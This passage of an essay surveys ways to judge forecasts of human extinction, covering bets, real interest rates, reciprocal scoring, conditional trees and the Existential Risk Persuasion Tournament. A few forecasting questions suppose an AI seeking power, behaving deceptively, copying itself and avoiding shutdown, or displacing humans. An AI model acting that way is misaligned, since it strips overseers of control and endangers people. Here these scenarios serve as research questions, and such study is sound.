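| Yearly discount, after inflation | Break-even credence, 2017 bet | Break-even credence, 2026 bet, counted as four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
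| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5.5% | About 0% | 38% |

So accepting the 2017 bet could show that Yudkowsky's credence was above 50%, or only that he was fairly keen to have $100.

If Yudkowsky could borrow elsewhere, the bet would reveal even less about his beliefs. With a bank loan of $100 at 3% above inflation, he would owe $147 in 2030 instead of $200. He would have to repay either lender only if the world survived, so the bank loan is better for him however likely he thinks extinction is. For Caplan, the bet pays more than a 3% bond, which would return $147 in the same futures in which Yudkowsky would owe him $200. Caplan therefore calls it mainly a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. Colbourn's second payment from an optimist carried a higher rate, about 19% a year, since the amount owed doubled in four years.

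Default is another problem. If Caplan thinks there is a 10% chance that Yudkowsky won't pay if the world survives, the probability of extinction at which Caplan breaks even falls from 50% to 44%, before any discounting. He could ask for collateral, but a pessimist who has to set aside $200 can't enjoy the $100. The risk of default matters more for bets large enough to affect how people live. Small bets have a different weakness, because people may accept them for publicity or fun. Yudkowsky's terms, for example, include the hope that Caplan's record of winning bets will help save the world.

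Caplan argues that people who really expected AI to kill everyone soon would borrow heavily and spend the money, and he has never met anyone who claimed to be doing this. This is some evidence that people don't fully act on their forecasts, but there are other reasons not to borrow. Someone who thinks extinction by 2030 is 50% likely also thinks there is a 50% chance of having to repay the debt. If she is trying to prevent extinction, she may particularly want money and a good reputation in the futures where she succeeds.

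### Whether interest rates reveal fear of extinction

Even if few individuals borrow in this way, a widespread fear of extinction might affect the whole economy. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that investors' expectations about AI should appear in long-term real interest rates. People save less if they expect to die before they can use the money. They also save less if they expect AI to make them rich, because they will need the money less. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

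In the simplest model, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + g/σ.

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. The term ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, and it includes the yearly risk of extinction. With ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and growth at 1%, the interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the interest rate would be 31%.

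When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument, real rates were far below that level. They reported in their original post that the American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% over 2022, and that Britain had sold a 50-year bond at a real rate of −2.4% in autumn 2021. They concluded that either investors thought such powerful AI unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly wrong.

Their evidence for the link with growth comes from professional forecasts for 89 countries and from bonds whose payments rise with inflation. On average, when expected growth rose by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes.

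Chow and colleagues rely mostly on studies of individuals for evidence of how the prospect of death affects saving and investment. People in parts of Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Someone who expects to die young may still save for their children, but extinction would remove that reason too.

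The closest evidence concerns nuclear war. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, found that people who feared a nuclear war more were less likely to save, even after accounting for many personal and economic differences. (Chow and colleagues' 2023 draft mistakenly reports the opposite result.) The survey covered only 431 Americans, and a nuclear war need not cause extinction, but the result fits the theory.

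Interest rates are much less sensitive to extinction than to explosive growth. A lender who sees a yearly extinction risk h, and would otherwise accept an interest rate r₀, now needs a rate r such that

(1 − h)(1 + r) = 1 + r₀,

so r is higher than r₀ by roughly h. Spread evenly over the life of a 30-year bond, different risks would have these effects:

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
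|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 8.0 |

A low interest rate on a 30-year bond is good evidence that investors don't think extinction within that time is nearly certain, but we can't tell from it whether they put the probability at 1% or 10%. It also provides no information about extinction after the bond matures.

Real interest rates have risen since 2022. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said in March 2026 that the American 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He still thought it was far too low if investors expected growth of 30% a year. His argument is convincing for growth but less so for extinction, because a 10% chance of extinction over the 30 years would add only about a third of a percentage point to the rate.

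By August the rate was about 3%. Almost nobody attributes the whole rise from 0.7% to fear of extinction, which would imply that investors now put the risk within 30 years at about 50%. Investors quoted in CNA's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) point to borrowing by governments and AI companies. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term rates to AI, mostly through expected growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). The economist Robin Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, instead blames government deficits, because long-term rates hardly moved when investors sold AI shares in November.

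Andrews and Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by examining interest rates on American bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Rates fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, rates would instead rise if faster progress made investors expect either extinction or rapid growth.

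Taken literally, that model implies that each release lowered investors' yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or 2.9 points over all 30 releases. Extreme outcomes include extinction and a world so rich that money no longer matters. Investors would therefore have started with a yearly probability of at least 2.9%, or about 59% over 30 years. Andrews and Farboodi find such large changes surprising and consider other explanations, such as that AI might enrich people who save most of their gains or make government debt safer.

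They also compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones. A change in extinction risk should affect the prices of both equally, leaving their ratio unchanged. The ratio did change, so fear of extinction or hope of limitless wealth can't be the whole explanation.

The economist Caleb Maresca has found that, in theory, the prospect of advanced AI can either raise or lower interest rates. In his *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households expect their wealth to determine how much AI labour they will control, and interest rates rise before the AI arrives. In a later model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Both models concern growth, so they don't refute the claim that fear of extinction raises rates. But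 if the prospect of AI can lower rates in one way while raising them in another, a low rate is weaker evidence that investors aren't afraid of extinction.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also rely on markets combining investors' knowledge well. Normally, an investor who spots a mistake in a price can profit from it, and her trades help correct it. If she thinks others underestimate future growth, she can sell long-term bonds now and buy them back more cheaply once rates rise. But if she thinks they underestimate the risk of extinction, the same trade pays only if they become frightened early enough for her to spend the profit.

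## Other ways to judge a forecaster

If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to collect on a bet or score a forecast. Some researchers therefore judge forecasters by what can be observed beforehand: what other forecasters say, whether certain earlier events happen, and how accurate their shorter-term forecasts have been.

Much of this work relies on superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament on world politics that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Each year the team gave the name to roughly the most accurate 2% of its forecasters. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters scored higher than the others on intelligence and political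 knowledge, were more open-minded, and spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. Most of the tournament's questions resolved within about a year.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose grading forecasters by how well they predict the forecasts of another skilled group. For extinction, it could work like this:

1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate.
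2. They ask everyone for the probability that humans will be extinct by 2100.
3. They find the median answer in each group.
4. They pay each forecaster more the closer she came to the other group's median.

If the other group's median is 2%, someone who said 3% earns more than someone who said 10%, and both can be paid the same day.

Forecasters are paid for agreeing with the other group, but they can't see its answers, so they have to predict them. If a forecaster expects that group to research the question carefully and report what it finds, her best guess at its median is the answer she would reach by careful research herself. Paying for agreement is therefore meant to encourage accuracy, because the accurate answer is the one target everyone can aim at without talking to each other.

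Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could settle on different numbers, however. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three give the same number. They could settle on any of the three, since nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they have to do it too in order to win.

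That argument relies on the rule that everyone must match. When the target is a median, one diligent person isn't enough to give the others a reason to change their forecasts. If Anna says 10% and everyone else in both groups says 0%, both medians are 0%, and anyone who joined her at 10% would lose money.

In a more general model, Karger and colleagues assume that every forecaster cares at least slightly about the truth, which solves this problem. Suppose everyone's honest estimate is 5%, and each person gives 10% weight to her own estimate and 90% to matching the others. If she expects the others to say 1%, she says

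0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4%.

But the others would reason in the same way and move up too. The only number at which nobody wants to move is 5%.

### Two studies

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers could later be checked. They recruited people online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the temperature in New York, the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. After excluding careless respondents, they had 1,284 participants, randomly assigned to three groups. Each group was offered five prizes of $100. They also asked 17 superforecasters the same questions.

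| Group | People | Who would win the prizes | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | People drawn at random | −0.34 |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | Those closest to the real outcomes | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Those closest to the superforecasters' answers | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Those closest to the real outcomes | −0.87 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring, and both did better than no incentive. On another measure, which also used each person's estimates of how high or low the quantity might go, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61).

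This is good evidence that people will work as hard to predict a respected panel's forecasts as to predict real outcomes. It is weaker evidence for the full method, because the reciprocal group was predicting the forecasts of superforecasters who were themselves trying to predict real outcomes. With extinction, both groups would be trying only to predict each other's forecasts.

The other study came closer to that. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen highly accurate forecasters and paid them for predicting each other's medians. The teams estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would change the total. Like forecasts of extinction, the policy forecasts can't be checked against an outcome, because nobody can observe what a policy would have done if a government had adopted it.

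The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 (1 would be perfect agreement). They expected the largest benefit, over 40,000 lives saved in 2020, from combining a mask mandate, mass distribution of masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. Later research supported some of their rankings, such as the small benefit from banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave less support to stay-at-home orders. Without a control group, we can't tell whether the scoring produced the agreement or the forecasters would have agreed anyway.

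The teams' forecasts of total deaths could be checked against what happened, and they were too low. The combined median for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, but the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the teams expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The 2020 count was within the range they considered plausible, and other forecasts at the time were similar. Still, the two teams agreed closely about the policies even though their combined forecasts badly underestimated the pandemic.

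### When both groups are wrong

Suppose everyone in both groups has read the same influential book and concluded that the risk of extinction is 1%, when the available evidence supports 10%. Both medians are then 1%, so everyone collects the full prize, and anyone who spotted the mistake and said 10% would earn less. Keeping the groups apart prevents collusion, but not errors that come from shared sources and habits of thought. Karger and colleagues exclude this case from their model by assuming that each forecaster's information is unbiased and that her errors are independent of everyone else's.

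In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions, so they call reciprocal scoring a "silver standard", to be used alongside real outcomes. Their main safeguard is to ask forecasters to predict both the outcome and their peers' forecasts on the same questions. As the shorter-term questions resolve, researchers can see whether the people who predict their peers well also predict events well. This could expose a shared mistake about, say, how fast AI is improving, but not one about whether a very capable AI would kill everyone, because the shorter-term questions could all resolve the same way whether or not the forecasters are right about that.

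A related problem arises when a forecaster knows she disagrees with her peers. If she thinks the risk is 30% but expects the other group's median to be 1%, she gets the best score by saying 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that she has little reason to expect bias from people with excellent records. But those records concern short-range questions, so their reply depends on how strong the evidence is that short-range skill carries over to forecasting extinction.

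She may also have information that the others lack. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Anyone who finds it still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. This is reassuring for COVID-19, but forecasters would be much more tempted to misreport their beliefs about extinction, where estimates can differ a hundredfold.

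### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Reciprocal scoring belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which reward people according to how their answers relate to other people's answers. In 2004 the psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec proposed a version called the Bayesian truth serum, which can reward an honest minority. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer then earns

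ln(actual share ÷ predicted share),

where the predicted share is an average of everyone's predictions. People earn a separate reward for predicting the shares accurately.

Suppose a survey asks whether the risk of extinction by 2100 is above 5%. On average, people predict that 15% will say yes, but 30% do. Each "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, and each "no" scores ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. The people who said yes score higher, despite being in the minority, because their answer was more common than predicted.

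Honesty is the best strategy because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will usually expect more agreement than a sceptic would predict. She therefore expects her real opinion to be surprisingly common, so she expects to earn the most by giving it. The proof requires everyone to have the same prior beliefs about how opinions are distributed, which is a strong assumption for a subject as divisive as extinction.

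Karger and colleagues cite research in which the truth serum made answers to online surveys more honest. In surveys about extinction, it would help researchers find out what people really think, which matters when some have a motive to exaggerate. But a sincere minority that has misread the evidence scores the same 0.69 as one that has read it correctly.

### Conditional trees

Another approach is to look for earlier events that would change the forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) ask experts which near-term developments would most change their estimate of extinction risk, and turn the answers into forecasting questions. A conditional tree branches on whether each development happens, and each branch ends in a new estimate of the risk.

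Take a tree with a single branching point. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that some warning sign appears by 2030. If it appears, she will put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 10%, and if it doesn't, at 1%. Her forecast today should therefore be

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%.

In 2030 people can see whether the sign appeared, so they can grade her 20% forecast in the usual way if she has answered enough such questions. They can also check whether she changes her extinction forecast as she said she would. If the sign appears and she stays at 2.8%, she should be able to point to other evidence that offset it.

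But the 10% and the 1% are also extinction forecasts, which nobody can grade. The forecaster could be excellent at predicting warning signs and still be badly wrong about what they imply for the risk of extinction.

A tree is useful only if it contains the right questions. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking whether the Red Sox will win baseball's World Series, which has a clear answer and no bearing on extinction. McCaslin and colleagues measure how much of a forecaster's uncertainty a question would remove on average. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p is its entropy,

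H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The forecaster's current estimate of 2.8% has an entropy of 0.128. Once she learns whether the sign appeared, the entropy will average 0.2 × H(10%) + 0.8 × H(1%) = 0.110, so the question removes about 14% of her uncertainty. A good question needs a sign that is reasonably likely as well as revealing. If the sign had only a 0.1% chance of appearing, and would still raise her forecast to 10%, the question would remove less than 0.1% of her uncertainty.

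### What experts and superforecasters wanted to know about AI

McCaslin and colleagues tried the method on the risk that AI reduces the human population below 5,000 by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each and used the answers to write 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then gave detailed forecasts on 13 of these questions, and 11 experts did the same for most of the 13. On average, the superforecasters put the risk at 0.25% and the experts put it at 17%.

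The table gives the share of uncertainty that some of the questions would remove for each group.

| Possible development | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and experts think the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from voting, moving freely, or using their money or the internet | 3.6% | 1.3% |
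| By 2050, developers try to shut down an expensive AI system because it has sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, investment in AI is high but signs of safety are poor | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters mostly wanted to see whether AI causes concrete harm, while the experts cared more about whether researchers learn to control it. If the last development in the table happened, the experts would on average raise their estimate of the risk, and the superforecasters would lower theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters assumed that a world without aligned AI of this kind was one where nobody had built such capable AI at all.

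These figures come from very few people, and only four to six experts answered each question. One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.6% in the second row. This person gave the development a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that answer, the average would be about 0.5%.

The interviews still seem to have produced more informative questions than forecasting websites had. The superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, and nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of those ten. Among questions due to resolve in 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average. The websites' users, however, choose questions for many reasons other than informativeness.

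Questions that resolve in 2050 or 2070 would remove 5.9% of the experts' uncertainty on average, compared with only 0.6% for those that resolve in 2030. So the answers the experts most want will arrive late, perhaps too late to act on. Forecasters also change their minds for reasons outside the tree. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of the risk, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%.

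The near-term questions can still show whose expectations are more accurate. One was whether, by 2030, developers or other experts will conclude after a costly incident that a leading laboratory's AI had behaved deceptively. The experts gave this a 66% chance and the superforecasters 32%, so either outcome would favour one group's view by about 2 to 1. But the groups' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of almost 70. Most of that disagreement concerns what happens later, so even many such questions might leave much of it unresolved.

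### Checking for contradictions

Researchers can catch some mistakes without waiting for any event. In Hickman's example, the sceptic's estimate of the risk after a cyberattack was too high to be consistent with the estimate before it. McCaslin and colleagues checked for this mistake in their survey and asked people who made it to revise their answers.

Forecasts for different periods also have to be consistent with each other. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, use nuclear war as an example. If the risk is 1% a year and the years are independent, the risk over a century is 63.4%. A forecaster might mistakenly average the yearly risks and get 1%, or add them and get 100%.

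A forecaster who contradicts herself must be wrong somewhere, so it is worth checking whether her forecasts are consistent. But these checks don't help us choose between two consistent forecasters, even if one puts the yearly risk of extinction at 0.001% and the other puts it at 1%.

### From two years to 2100

The forecasters who have been most accurate so far deserve more trust about extinction only if people who forecast well over two years also do better than others over many decades. Their skill must also carry over from the subjects of their earlier questions to extinction. And they must have shown that they can judge rare events, since anyone can build a good record by predicting that nothing unusual will happen.

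There is little evidence about how well people forecast decades ahead. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found it hard to learn much from past forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Many were too vague to check, few came with probabilities, and researchers usually had no simple method to compare them with.

Tetlock and colleagues avoided most of these problems by returning to old forecasts. In 1988 they had asked 13 people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they asked 34 people the same question, and also which national borders would change. By 2022 they could score all the answers.

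Forecasts about both nuclear weapons and borders became less accurate with time, and the errors grew about 2.5 times faster for borders. Specialists in nuclear weapons had an average Brier score (where zero is perfect) of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else. The nuclear specialists also beat a forecast of no change and one based on how often such changes happened over the period. Specialists in border disputes scored 0.097, no better than the non-specialists' 0.092.

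So people with relevant knowledge can keep a forecasting advantage for 25 years. But that knowledge helped on one subject in world politics and not on another, which is a reason to be careful about extending anyone's record to extinction. The samples were small, and the nuclear result depends on only three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also compared groups of people, so their results don't show whether the individuals who did best over 5 years were still the best after 25.

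They then asked how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The specialists' good record therefore depended partly on there being no nuclear war, and we can't tell from the record alone whether they had judged that risk well or the world had been lucky.

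Karger and colleagues hope that reciprocal scoring will slow the loss of accuracy as forecasts look further ahead, because forecasters who get feedback within days may take more care than those who wait decades. In one illustration, they assume rates of decline that leave a 50-year forecast with 47% of its short-range accuracy with reciprocal scoring and 13% without it. These rates are guesses, and testing them would take most of the 50 years.

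The most direct evidence on extinction comes from the 2022 tournament on global dangers, in which people answered short-range questions and also gave probabilities of extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) compared each person's accuracy on those 38 questions with their views on the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so people who thought extinction likely had been about as accurate as those who thought it very unlikely.

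Short-range skill may still be relevant, because thirty-eight questions over three years are a noisy measure of it, and noise hides correlations. Many of the questions also concerned unlikely events or slow trends, and individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Someone could therefore do well on these questions without the judgement needed to foresee a sudden change. A larger set of questions from the tournament resolves in 2030, when the researchers plan to test whether forecasters who were accurate over three years are still accurate over eight.

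## What forecasters have said and how their early answers turned out

The people who answered those short-range questions also forecast extinction itself, cause by cause. They took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, counts 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts who worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change.

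Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the design in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their numbers at every stage but had to give reasons for them, and they wrote more than five million words.

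The organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on the accuracy of the short-range forecasts. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, paying participants for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The medians that people usually quote for those dates come from the participants' own forecasts, which were not paid. Teammates also voted on whose explanations were most useful, and the winners got cash prizes.

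### The forecasts of October 2022

Participants could revise the forecasts below until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Extinction again means a population below 5,000. The medians come from Hadshar, Karger's interview and the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
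|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% (nuclear experts) |
| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% (all experts) |

In a separate survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01% and from natural ones at 0.0018%. The organisers had left these questions out of the main tournament because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

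The two groups agreed almost exactly about asteroids and similar hazards, where scientists have data on past frequencies. Karger takes this agreement as a sign that the experts don't exaggerate every danger. A risk of 0.0043% over 78 years is about 1 in 1.8 million a year, roughly half the strictest limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues drew from the survival record. For hazards without data on past frequencies, the experts' figures were seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

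The superforecasters' medians for the separate causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the organisers asked about the total separately and medians don't have to add up. Some forecasters may also have allowed for causes that were not on the list.

Participants also estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humans die within five years. The superforecasters put the chance by 2100 at 9%, and the experts put it at 20%. The ranking of dangers can depend on how the event is defined. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause such a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but AI five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

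The superforecasters and the AI experts disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near term. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, and the AI experts put it at 0.02%, 200 times as high. The experts' probability was about 37 times as high for extinction by 2050 and about eight times as high for extinction by 2100.

### Four months of argument

Discussion mostly didn't bring the groups together, though the organisers had hoped it would. In their first private forecasts, the superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5% and the AI experts put it at 6%. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high. Karger warned against reading much into the change because other things had happened at the same time, including more public attention to AI safety.

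A median can also fall without anyone changing their mind. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If five experts say 1%, 2%, 6%, 10% and 20%, and the two with the highest estimates leave, the median drops from 6% to 2%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely the less the outcome could embarrass them. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

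The first observation is weak evidence of bias, because someone who expects AI to improve at an accelerating rate would show the same pattern. Suppose two quantities start at 1, and one doubles every year while the other grows by 2 a year. After three years they are at 8 and 7, but after ten years the first has passed 1,000 and the second is at 21. Two people who disagree sharply about the end of the century may therefore give similar forecasts for 2025. The second observation is better evidence, because it concerns a mistake that the researchers could check.

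Participants also had practical complaints. One recalled waiting over a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. Karger described exchanges in which an expert cited the probabilities in Toby Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion, and neither made any progress after that.

### Why good predictors of other people gave lower risks

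Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction from every cause. Hadshar gives the medians for the top fifth of each group. For extinction from AI by 2100, the median was 0.088% among the top 16 superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters, and 0.24% among the top five AI experts, compared with 3% among all AI experts.

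If people who understand others' views also judge the world more accurately, the superforecasters' success at predicting those views is a reason to prefer their lower figures. There is some evidence of this link for short-range questions but none yet for long-range ones. Hadshar also suggests that superforecasters may simply know what their friends think, since they are a fairly small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other. They did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

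The finding could also arise if people assume that others agree with them. Someone who put the risk at 0.4% and guessed that everyone else did too would have come very close to the superforecasters' median without any special insight, while someone who did the same with 20% would have been far off. The most worried participants did overestimate other people's worry, so this probably explains at least part of the result.

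A reader of the announcement noted that some forecasters with excellent recent records, including the Metaculus community and a team called Samotsvety, estimated a higher risk from AI than the average superforecaster did. The reader admitted that these were a few cases picked after the fact.

### Putting the two sides together again

In April and May 2023 the institute tested whether better discussion would help. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for an eight-week project with video calls and shared reading. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which the institute defined as extinction or unrecoverable collapse, by 2100.

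The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

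The institute then looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was a finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, or a similar body that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would, on average, shrink the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

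The sceptics and the worried group disagreed largely about timing. Both expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But the worried group's median forecast was that AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, while the sceptics' median was 2450.

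The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next 1,000 years, and the worried group gave 40%. Those harms included a halving of the population and very low well-being as well as extinction, so the groups agreed less than the figures suggest. One reader who otherwise shared the worried group's view thought extinction about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

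The two sides also started with different views of the world. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. In the earlier tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI had tended to do the same for nuclear war and disease. Karger suggests that they may share a belief that civilisation is fragile, which could be either an insight or a bias. An argument about AI alone is unlikely to change such a belief.

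### How the early questions turned out

In the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group had given to language models scoring at least as well as they did on three tests, and to an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

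| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Favours the experts by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 to 1 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 to 1 |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 to 1 |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Multiplying the ratios in the last column gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that assumes the four results were independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. One result alone favours the experts by between two and four to one.

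The experts' forecasts on climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and the experts 60 times. The experts had also expected faster change than the superforecasters in AI, where they turned out to be more accurate. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore come partly from a general expectation of rapid progress, as well as from what they knew about AI.

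Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who would have ranked at about the third percentile of participants. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Karger had told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that he expected muddled results, possibly with the experts ahead on AI.

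Since accurate forecasters were no more and no less worried about extinction than inaccurate ones, the 38 questions don't tell us which group to believe about 2100. The superforecasters' surprise about AI is still a reason for them to raise their estimates, by their own account. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and about 20 AI experts said how likely extinction would be if AI that could cheaply replace human labour, or transform the world as much, arrived by 2070:

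| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| If such AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

If everyone became certain that such AI was coming by 2070, the superforecasters would raise their figure more than fourfold, but the experts' figure would still be six times as high. Differing views on how soon such AI will arrive therefore explain only a little of the disagreement. Most of it is about what very capable AI would do and how people would respond, and mathematics contests and language tests do not directly measure either.

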